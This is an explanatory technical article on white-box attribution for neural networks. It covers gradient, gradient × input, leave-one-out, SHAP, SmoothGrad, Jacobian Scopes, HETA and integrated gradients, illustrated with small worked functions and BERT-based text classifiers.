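# White-box attribution: tracing a neural network's output back to the words of its input

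## Why neural networks are called black boxes, and what an attribution is

White-box attribution is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are mostly right. For example, a network trained on labelled film reviews takes a review and returns a score for "positive". An attribution method assigns each word of the review a number for its contribution to that score. The method is white-box if it uses the network's internals rather than only its inputs and outputs.

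People want such numbers largely because models can get the right answer for the wrong reasons. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) mentions a competition-winning model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright tag. A text classifier can fail in the same way, for instance by giving a higher score to any review that names a respected actor. If the shortcut also works on the test set, test accuracy does not expose the problem, but a list of word scores might.

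### From a sentence to a score

Most current language systems are transformers, a network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The easiest kind to follow is a classifier built on BERT, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT is much smaller than current chatbots, but classifiers like it are still used. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) lists them among the standard tools for quick, bounded decisions, such as whether an email is spam. He reports that such specialised models respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds.

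Before BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) can process the review "The acting is superb", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of BERT's two versions. It adds a vector for the token's position and another that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to, and from then on it works only with numbers.

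Twelve layers follow, and each has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. For position $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with each position's key (multiply matching entries, add up the results), divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

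$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

These shares are the attention weights. If the scaled dot products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The block then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector already at position $i$. Each layer has twelve such units, called heads, which run in parallel, each with its own matrices.

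The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result to the original vector. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the block could compute only weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Normalisation steps also rescale the vectors, but they play no part in what follows.

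After the last layer, the classifier computes the dot product of the vector at the classification token's position with a learned weight vector for each class. Each dot product is that class's logit, or raw score. A final softmax converts the logits to probabilities. For example, logits of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative" give "positive" a probability of 0.82.

Many attribution methods also need the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when an input number changes slightly. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6, so raising $x$ by 0.01 raises $f$ by about 0.06. Software computes the gradients of a logit with respect to every input number in a single backward pass through the layers, as it does in training to adjust the weights. Words can't change by small amounts, so gradients for text are taken with respect to the numbers in their embeddings, which can.

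### Secret models and unreadable ones

Neural networks are called black boxes even though none of the steps above is mysterious. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary functions. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) makes the same distinction, defining a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, uses the term more narrowly, for a model that an outsider can query but not inspect.

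Two language models from OpenAI show the difference between a secret network and an unreadable one. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), an account for lay readers, describes GPT-3 as 577 grids of numbers containing 175 billion weights in total. One grid serves as a dictionary, and its row for "dog" holds 12,288 numbers. Outsiders cannot look up that row because GPT-3's weights are secret (and surely unreadable as well). OpenAI published the older GPT-2, so anyone can print its row for "dog", along with the rest of the model, and still have no idea why it continued a particular sentence the way it did.

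Publishing a network's weights ends the secrecy but doesn't make the network easier to understand, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) gives two reasons. The weights interact nonlinearly, so knowing each value barely helps a person predict how an input turns into an output. The abstract properties that a deep network has learned also don't correspond to individual weights. In attention, for example, an entry in the matrix that produces value vectors affects other positions only after multiplication by an attention weight, which depends on every token in the sentence. The same entry can therefore matter a great deal in one review and hardly at all in another.

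Secrecy and unreadability are both common in 2026. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, observe that most high-performing language models sit behind closed interfaces, and that scale and complexity make even the open ones hard to understand. White-box methods can't help an outsider explain a closed model, because they need gradients or activations that the interface withholds. They are useful when the weights are public but too numerous to interpret directly. Even the smaller BERT has 110 million. A white-box method condenses the part of the model's computation that bears on one prediction into a score for each token.

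The term "white-box" can mislead because some writers call a simple, readable model a "white-box model". A white-box method is a procedure with access to a model's internals, and that model is usually not readable.

### What access to the internals adds

For some tasks, a readable model performs as well as an unreadable one, so there is no need to explain the unreadable one. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds recognised as readable. Rudin urges the use of readable models for all high-stakes decisions and gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts about equally well.

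Rudin's case is strongest where the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age. It is harder to apply to text because, as Guidotti and colleagues point out, predictive models need words converted into vectors first, and the readable model types do not apply directly to such data. Unreadable models therefore often remain in use for language, which raises the question of how much of Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanation applies to attributions. One of her objections is that an explanation which imitates a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect imitation could replace the black box. This applies only indirectly to attributions, because a list of word scores makes no predictions and imitates nothing, though it can still be wrong about what mattered. Another objection, that marking where the evidence lies leaves out how the network used it, applies directly. Rudin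 shows a photograph whose highlighted regions look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

Query-only methods explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. LIME makes many copies of the input with various words missing, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The fitted weights are the word scores. SHAP measures how much a word adds to the output when it joins a subset of the other words, and averages this over all the subsets using a method from game theory. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, so in practice SHAP estimates the average from a sample. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes SHAP as having strong mathematical guarantees but requiring a combinatorial amount of computation. LIME also samples, and Samek and colleagues warn that its result may depend on the sample.

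Both methods run on open models as well as closed ones, so white-box methods are not indispensable for open models. But access to a model's internals makes attribution faster, because one backward pass yields gradients for all tokens at once. It also lets a method follow the computation the model performed on the actual sentence, which a query-only method has to infer from the model's behaviour on other sentences, many of them garbled. However, methods that pass the output backward through the layers need a procedure designed around each type of layer, as Samek and colleagues note. Standard query-only methods also struggle when a provider returns text with no scores. For that case, Rezaee and colleagues train a separate model on prompts and responses, and use it to estimate which prompt sentences influenced which parts of the answer.

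Language models can also be asked to give their reasons in text. Rezaee and colleagues regard this as circular, because the explanation comes from the same process that is in doubt. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on ten datasets. Three language models judged whether pairs of database records describe the same thing and gave word-level reasons for their verdicts. The reasons were often unstable and only weakly faithful, meaning that they did not closely reflect what the model computed. They could still be plausible, meaning that they matched what a person would expect. Established query-only methods, which measure the model's behaviour from outside, proved much more trustworthy, but they require an amount of computation that Teofili and colleagues call prohibitive for large models. The result comes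 from one task. It supports measuring a model's behaviour over asking the model for its reasons, but it doesn't show whether white-box or query-only methods are better.

### One number per token

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use "attribution" for a narrow problem: decomposing a single prediction into contributions from the input's features. With tokens as the features, an attribution is a map

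$$A(f, x, c) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$$

which takes a model $f$, an input $x$ of $n$ tokens and a chosen output $c$, and returns one real number for each token. It is local, meaning that it concerns this input only. "Superb" may get a high score in one review and a negative one in a review that says "hardly superb".

The definition specifies an output because a network has many, and a word that raises the logit for "positive" may lower the one for "negative". The output is usually the score of the predicted class. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares explaining this score with explaining the loss, the training penalty for missing the correct label, which is a different target whenever the model is wrong.

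This definition is so loose that a procedure returning random numbers would satisfy it. Ruling out such a procedure requires further conditions, and methods differ in which conditions they meet. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports scores should also report the assumptions behind them.

Gradient-based methods also don't directly produce the one score per token that the definition requires. A ten-token sentence enters the smaller BERT as 7,680 numbers, 768 per token, and these methods score each number. Someone has to decide how to combine each token's 768 scores into one. Suppose embeddings had just two dimensions, and two tokens had the same gradient, (3, −4), but different embeddings.

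| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (3, −4) |
| Norm of the gradient | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient times embedding, entry by entry | (6, −4) | (3, −8) |
| Sum of those products (the dot product) | 2 | −5 |
| Mean of those products | 1 | −2.5 |
| Norm of those products | 7.2 | 8.5 |

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Tokens A and B have the same gradient norm, but their dot products show that A supports the output and B opposes it. The mean of the products is their sum divided by the number of dimensions, so using the mean instead of the sum never changes a ranking. The norm of the products discards their signs. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) sensibly recommends using the norm to measure the size of a contribution and the dot product to find out whether the token counted for or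 against a decision.

If the tokenizer has split a word into pieces, the pieces' scores need combining too. Adding signed scores keeps the total for the sentence unchanged, while adding norms tends to favour words split into many pieces.

### Where weight times input is enough

One type of model leaves nothing to argue about. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

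$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

Let $x_i$ count how often word $i$ occurs in a review, and let the weights $w_i$ be 2.0 for "superb", 0.1 for "acting", −1.5 for "thin" and 0 for "plot", with a constant $b$ of 0.2. The review "superb acting, thin plot" then scores 0.8. Samek and colleagues take each word's term in the sum, $w_i x_i$, as its contribution, which gives 2.0, 0.1, −1.5 and 0. These contributions and the constant add up to the score. Their signs show which words raised the score and which lowered it, and a word that does not occur gets zero.

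Deleting a word gives the same attribution. Without "superb", the score falls from 0.8 to −1.2, a drop of 2.0. In general, setting $x_i$ to zero changes the output of a linear model by $w_i x_i$ whatever the other words are, which is why the different methods agree. The gradient alone is a partial exception. It equals $w_i$, so it assigns 2.0 to "superb" even in reviews where the word is absent. Multiplying it by the input makes it agree with the other methods.

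Such a model cannot handle "not superb" because it adds a fixed amount for "not" to a fixed amount for "superb", when the effect of "not" should depend on what comes after it. Transformers can represent that dependence, so their inputs no longer contribute independently to the output. Taylor expansion can extend weight times input to a network by treating the network as linear in a small region around some reference input, but Samek and colleagues show that this works only if the function is nearly linear there. Their counterexample is $x \cdot y$ near the origin, where the two inputs matter only jointly.

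### Two small functions and the test of removal

Two functions of two inputs are enough to show what goes wrong. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent the strengths of two words, and an absent word has strength zero.

The redundancy example is $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $x = (2, 1)$. The function adds the evidence from the two words but caps the score at 1. A single neuron can compute this, since $\min(1, s) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - s)$. The example is like a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word alone would have given the maximum score.

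The gate example is $f(x) = x_1 \cdot x_2$ at $x = (2, 3)$, where its output is 6. One input scales the other, as an attention weight scales a value vector.

The most direct way to score a word is to take it out and see what happens. Leave-one-out gives token $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

This method runs the model once on the full input and once more for each token. It needs the model to return a score, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. For the two small functions, setting an input to zero is enough to remove it, but for text we have to choose what removing a token means. Deleting a token shifts all the later ones. *More Than Words* (2021) instead simulates dropping a token by replacing it with the vocabulary's entry for unknown words. BERT has a mask token for hidden words, but Devlin and colleagues note that it appears only during the first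 phase of training and never while the model learns its final task, so the resulting classifier hasn't been trained to handle it.

In the redundancy example, the full output is 1. Without $x_1$ it is still $\min(1, 1) = 1$, and without $x_2$ it is still $\min(1, 2) = 1$, so the leave-one-out scores are (0, 0). But removing both words lowers the output to 0, so together they produced the entire score.

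Removing either input to the gate lowers the output from 6 to 0, so each input gets a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the original output of 6.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reading of a removal test, which is that a token has no influence if removing it does not change the output. By that reading, neither word in the redundancy example has any influence. The measured change is correct, but the inference fails because the effect of removing one word depends on whether the other is still present. When the words are removed one after the other in the redundancy example, the first removal leaves the output unchanged and the second lowers it by 1, whichever word goes first. In the gate example, the first removal lowers the output by 6 and the second has no effect. SHAP averages each word's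 effect over both orders, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for the redundancy example and (3, 3) for the gate example.

SHAP and leave-one-out measure different things, and both sets of numbers are right. Leave-one-out's (0, 0) is correct for an editor who wants to know which single word to cut to lower the redundancy score, because cutting either word alone won't lower it. SHAP's numbers add up to 1, so they suit someone who wants to divide the score of 1 among the words behind it. Finding out how the score would respond if one word were one per cent stronger takes yet another calculation. In a linear model, weight times input is enough to answer all three questions. When words can stand in for one another or multiply one another, "the part a word played" has several meanings, and an attribution method has to use one of them.

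## Sensitivity: scoring words by the gradient

Gradient methods score a word by how the output would respond if the word's embedding changed slightly. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the chosen output with respect to it, a vector with one entry per embedding dimension. The gradient score is the length of that vector. Gradient × input is its dot product with the embedding:

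$$\text{gradient score}_i = \|g_i\| \qquad\qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = g_i \cdot e_i$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give both scores for every token. The backward pass takes less computation than in training because attribution doesn't need the gradients of the weights. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, run on a workstation graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027.

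### From pixels to words

The gradient score for deep networks comes from computer vision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they scored each pixel by the size of its gradient. They used these scores to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on the locations of objects. Their network had trained only on image labels, so its gradients must have held some information about where the objects were.

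Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the idea to film reviews. Their network built a vector for each sentence and combined these into a verdict on the review. They scored sentences by the absolute value of gradient × input, using the gradient of the training loss for the opposite verdict instead of the gradient of a logit. They then gave only the top-scoring fifth of each review's sentences to a separate, simpler classifier. It classified 82.8 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent on full reviews and 73.2 per cent on randomly chosen sentences. The selected sentences evidently carried the sentiment, but a second classifier's results can't show whether the original network relied on them.

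*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) measured a word's sensitivity by taking the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to each dimension of the word's embedding. The norm of these derivatives gives one number per word.

### What each score estimates

Both scores follow from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as linear around the actual input. If the embeddings change from $e$ to $e'$, then

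$$f(e') \approx f(e) + \sum_i g_i \cdot (e'_i - e_i)$$

If one token's embedding moves a small distance $\varepsilon$, the output rises most when the move is along the gradient, and the rise is then $\varepsilon\|g_i\|$. For a gradient of (3, −4), whose norm is 5, a step of 0.01 in that direction raises the output by 0.05. A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient leaves the output unchanged. The gradient score therefore measures how much the output rises, per unit of distance, under the most effective small change to the embedding. It has no sign, and it doesn't depend on the direction of the word's own embedding.

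To get gradient × input, replace the token's embedding with the zero vector, so that $e'_i - e_i = -e_i$. The expansion becomes

$$f(e) - f(e \text{ with } e_i = 0) \approx g_i \cdot e_i$$

The left side is the leave-one-out score, where removing a token means setting its embedding to zero. Gradient × input is thus a linear estimate of this score for all tokens at once, showing roughly how much each word added to the output. The estimate is accurate if the function is close to linear all the way from the embedding to zero.

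Denil and colleagues derive the same dot product differently. Looking up a word is equivalent to multiplying the table of embeddings by a list that has a 1 in the word's place and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is $g_i \cdot e_i$. Reducing the 1 to 0.99 would therefore lower the output by about a hundredth of the word's gradient × input score.

A small change to a word's embedding doesn't correspond to any edit to the text. BERT's vocabulary is 30,000 separate points in a 768-dimensional space, and an embedding shifted by 0.01 generally belongs to no word. In an image, by contrast, a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) interprets the gradient score as identifying the words that need to change least to change the class score most, as Simonyan and colleagues had done for pixels. But "superb" can only change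 into another word, whose embedding is some distance away.

The Taylor expansion can still estimate the effect of such a swap. Suppose a token has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (3, −4), and we replace it with a word whose embedding is (1, 2). The embedding changes by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in the output is −3 − 4 = −7. This estimate assumes the gradient stays the same between the two embeddings, which it usually doesn't in a deep network. Gradient × input makes the same assumption between the token's embedding and the zero vector, which isn't the embedding of any word.

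### Flat functions and multiplied inputs

The two small functions show what the assumption costs.

| | Redundancy: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (2, 1) | Gate: $x_1 \cdot x_2$ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | (6, 6) |
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (6, 6) |

In the redundancy example, the inputs add up to 3, far above the cap of 1, so small changes to either have no effect on the output and both gradient methods return zero. In the gate example, the derivative with respect to each input is the value of the other input, so the gradient is (3, 2). Multiplying by the inputs gives (6, 6), which adds up to 12 when the output is only 6. This is the same double counting as with leave-one-out.

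Gradient × input matches leave-one-out exactly for the gate because the product is linear in each input when the other is fixed. The match in the redundancy example is a coincidence, since leave-one-out gives zero there only because the remaining word is enough to reach the cap. If the second word is absent, so that the input is (2, 0), removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. Leave-one-out then gives $x_1$ a score of 1, but its gradient is still zero. A gradient method can therefore give a score of zero to the only word that supports a prediction, if that word supports it strongly enough.

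### Noisy gradients and averaging

Gradients in deep networks also tend to be noisy. If a network's nonlinear functions replace negative numbers with zero, its output consists of many linear pieces (leaving aside attention and normalisation), each with its own gradient. A tiny change in the input can cross from one piece to the next, and the gradient then jumps although the output hardly changes. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ behaves similarly. It stays within 0.01 of $x$, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11, so the derivative at a single point is almost no guide to the overall slope of 1.

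*SmoothGrad* (2017) proposes averaging. Its method adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In the sine example, the ripples cancel and the average approaches 1, as long as the noise is wide compared with the ripples. Averaging also works with other gradient-based methods. It takes $n$ backward passes instead of one, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the result is less precisely local.

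The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$. For images, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that levels of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values produced sharper maps. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that some noisy copies then fall outside the range of valid images and add noise of their own. This objection is harder to answer for text, because almost every noisy copy consists of vectors that don't correspond to any word.

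According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), SmoothGrad was also meant to handle features with a strong overall effect but a small local derivative. It helps only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. In the redundancy example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input practically never brings the sum below 1, so the average gradient stays at zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the sum falls below 1 in about 8 per cent of the noisy copies and the average gradient is about (0.08, 0.08), but the noise is then as large as the weaker word's input value.

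### Jacobian Scopes: the gradient of a whole prediction

Two methods from 2026 try to fix gradient attribution for language models. *Jacobian Scopes* takes the gradient of a different output than usual. A language model that predicts the next token computes a final vector $y$, and each token's logit is the dot product of $y$ with that token's learned output vector. Attribution methods usually take the gradient of one token's logit, which is awkward when several continuations are acceptable. For example, when LLaMA-3.2 translated a difficult line of Dante, it spread its prediction over several phrasings, and the logit of one word covers only one of them.

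The method starts from the Jacobian $J_t$, the matrix of derivatives of every entry of $y$ with respect to every entry of input token $t$'s embedding. It then picks a direction $v$ and scores the token by how strongly it can move $y$ along that direction:

$$\text{influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|$$

Since $v \cdot y$ is a single number, one backward pass gives the scores for all tokens, without computing the full Jacobian. *Jacobian Scopes* proposes three directions for $v$.

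Semantic Scope uses the output vector of a chosen token as $v$, so $v \cdot y$ is that token's logit and the method is the same as the ordinary gradient score.

Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small move of $y$ changes the predicted distribution most. The obvious approach would be to take the gradient of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. But the divergence between the original prediction and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is zero for every token. How fast the divergence grows depends on its curvature instead, which is the matrix

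$$F = W^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$$

where $W$ holds the output vectors and $p$ the predicted probabilities. Computing $F$ takes no further passes through the network. Fisher Scope keeps only its leading eigenvector, the most sensitive direction. On the smallest LLaMA-3.2 model that direction accounted for about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity on average, but using 256 directions improved the results only marginally.

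Temperature Scope measures how much each input word affects the model's confidence. It takes the gradient of the length of $y$, because that length multiplies all the logits, and a greater length sharpens the probabilities. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The method suits forecasts of number series, where the model spreads its probability over many neighbouring values and no single value is the answer.

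The test covered six models with 1 to 4 billion weights, two each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. Each model predicted the last word of 1,000 story passages and of 1,000 English translations from German. For each method, the experimenters zeroed the embeddings of the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best Scope caused a significantly larger fall than the better of two older methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Of the remaining two comparisons, one was inconclusive and integrated gradients did better in the other.

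The count of ten slightly overstates the Scopes' advantage, because it compares the best of three Scopes with the best of two rival methods, picked separately for each combination from the same results. No single Scope won all ten. The margins are also small. On story passages with the smallest LLaMA, the summary score was −1.32 for the best Scope, −1.28 for gradient × input and −0.26 for random tokens (lower is better). The test computed gradient × input as the norm of the entry-by-entry products, so it did not include the signed dot product.

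The best Scope was always Fisher or Temperature, neither of which uses the identity of the correct word. In most settings, they still matched or beat the methods that target this word at finding the tokens its probability depended on. According to *Jacobian Scopes*, this is because the tokens that move the whole distribution are the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

All three Scopes are still first-order in the network itself. If $y$ does not respond to small changes in a token, $J_t$ is zero, and so is the score for any $v$. The redundancy example therefore still scores (0, 0).

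### HETA: adding second derivatives

The other repair adds curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The second-order Taylor expansion is

$$f(x') \approx f(x) + g \cdot (x' - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x' - x)^\top H (x' - x)$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives. Curvature accounts exactly for the gate's double counting. Its second derivative with respect to both inputs together is 1, and those with respect to either input alone are 0. For the removal of both words, the gradient term predicts a fall of 12 from an output of 6. The curvature term adds back 6, which gives the correct final value of 0.

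Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, don't use curvature as a correction of this kind. For a model that predicts the next token, they give each earlier token $i$ the score

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$S_i$ sums absolute second derivatives for the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token, so it is a form of leave-one-out. $M_i$ is a share, computed from attention weights and value vectors, that limits credit to tokens with a route to the prediction. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. The Hessian would have about 59 million entries even for a ten-token sentence in the smaller BERT, so the method estimates $S_i$ by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require forming the full matrix.

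Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion weights. One test perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how far the prediction shifts. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, HETA scored 10.3 in this test on a dataset of long-range word relations, and the best competing method scored 2.05. But in a standard deletion test on the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, the best competing method 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.52. Another metric is the share of attribution on the relevant passage minus the share on an irrelevant one. Its results are hard to interpret, because this difference can't exceed 1, yet the reported scores for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10.

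The evidence that curvature helps is weaker. In a test of whether the five top-ranked tokens included real evidence for the answer, the full method succeeded in 86 per cent of cases. That fell to 77 per cent without the curvature term, 73 without the masking term and 70 without the attention share, so curvature contributed the least of the three. Replacing the curvature term with squared gradients cut the running time from 455 to 240 seconds per 1,000 texts and lowered a deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52.

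The main formula for $S_i$ includes only second derivatives within a single token's embedding, so it misses curvature between words. In the gate, all the curvature is between the two words, so both get a curvature score of 0. An appendix defines $S_i$ to include other tokens, which would give each word a score of 1.

Curvature doesn't help where a function is flat. Pramanik and colleagues motivate their method with a unit that outputs zero until its inputs add up to more than 2, and they point out that its gradient at (0, 0) doesn't reveal this. Its second derivatives at (0, 0) are zero too, as are those of the redundancy example at (2, 1). HETA's masking term doesn't help in the redundancy example either, because the output stays at 1 when only one word is hidden. The output starts to fall only when $x_1 + x_2$ drops below 1, and no derivative at (2, 1), of any order, contains that information.

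## Contribution measured from a baseline: integrated gradients

In the redundancy example, the gradient is zero at the actual input, but it is 1 for each word closer to zero evidence, before the sum reaches the cap. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the path from a reference input to the actual one. The reference input, called the baseline, should represent "no information".

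A baseline specifies what a contribution is compared with, which gradient scores leave open. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Someone who blames snow for a late train is comparing it with the same train on a clear day. With a baseline $x'$, the amount to divide among the words is the difference $f(x) - f(x')$.

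### The average gradient along a line

The method draws a straight line from the baseline to the input. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the input is $z_\alpha = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Each input number's score is its total change multiplied by its average gradient on the line:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\partial_i f(z_\alpha)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to input number $i$ at the point $z_\alpha$. For text, a token's score is the sum of the attributions to the entries of its embedding. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so with a zero baseline the formula reduces to weight times input.

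In the redundancy example with a baseline of (0, 0), the line consists of the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, where the evidence adds up to $3\alpha$. Both derivatives are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/3 and 0 after that, so both average 1/3. Multiplying these averages by 2 and 1 gives scores of (2/3, 1/3). In the gate example, the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative for $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and the derivative for $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1. Multiplying these averages by 2 and 3 gives scores of (3, 3).

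| | Redundancy (output 1) | Gate (output 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | (6, 6) |
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (6, 6) |
| SHAP | (1/2, 1/2) | (3, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | (3, 3) |

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. To see why, let $u(\alpha)$ be the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the line. By the chain rule,

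$$u'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side gives $u(1) - u(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. A kink such as the one at the cap doesn't change this result, because the output is continuous there and the line crosses the kink at a single point.

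In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough points. With 10 points in the redundancy example, three lie below the cap, so the scores are (0.6, 0.3) and fall 10 per cent short of the output. With 50 points, they are (0.64, 0.32) and fall 4 per cent short. This checks only the scores' total, so (0.32, 0.64) would pass equally well.

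Sundararajan and colleagues also tried the method on a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. The scores mostly matched handwritten rules. For example, "how many" counted towards a numeric answer. The scores also showed that the word "charles" counted towards a yes/no question.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method mainly by conditions they think any attribution method should meet. They gave up on experimental tests because they couldn't find one that showed whether a bad result came from unnatural inputs created by the test, a flaw in the model or a flaw in the attribution method.

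| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline | $\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$ | Breaks it |
| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the output differs too, that feature's score is not zero | $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$ imply $\phi_i(f) \neq 0$ | Breaks it |
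| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | $f$ does not depend on $x_i$ implies $\phi_i(f) = 0$ | Meets it |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | $f(z) = g(z)$ for all $z$ implies $\phi(f) = \phi(g)$ | Meets it |
| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores | $\phi(af + bg) = a\phi(f) + b\phi(g)$ | Meets it |
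| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | $f$ is unchanged by swapping features $i$ and $j$, $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$ imply $\phi_i(f) = \phi_j(f)$ | Meets it |

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change in output. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts works through the standard case where gradient × input fails, which is the redundancy example at (2, 0). The only word present has a gradient of zero, but integrated gradients gives it about 1.

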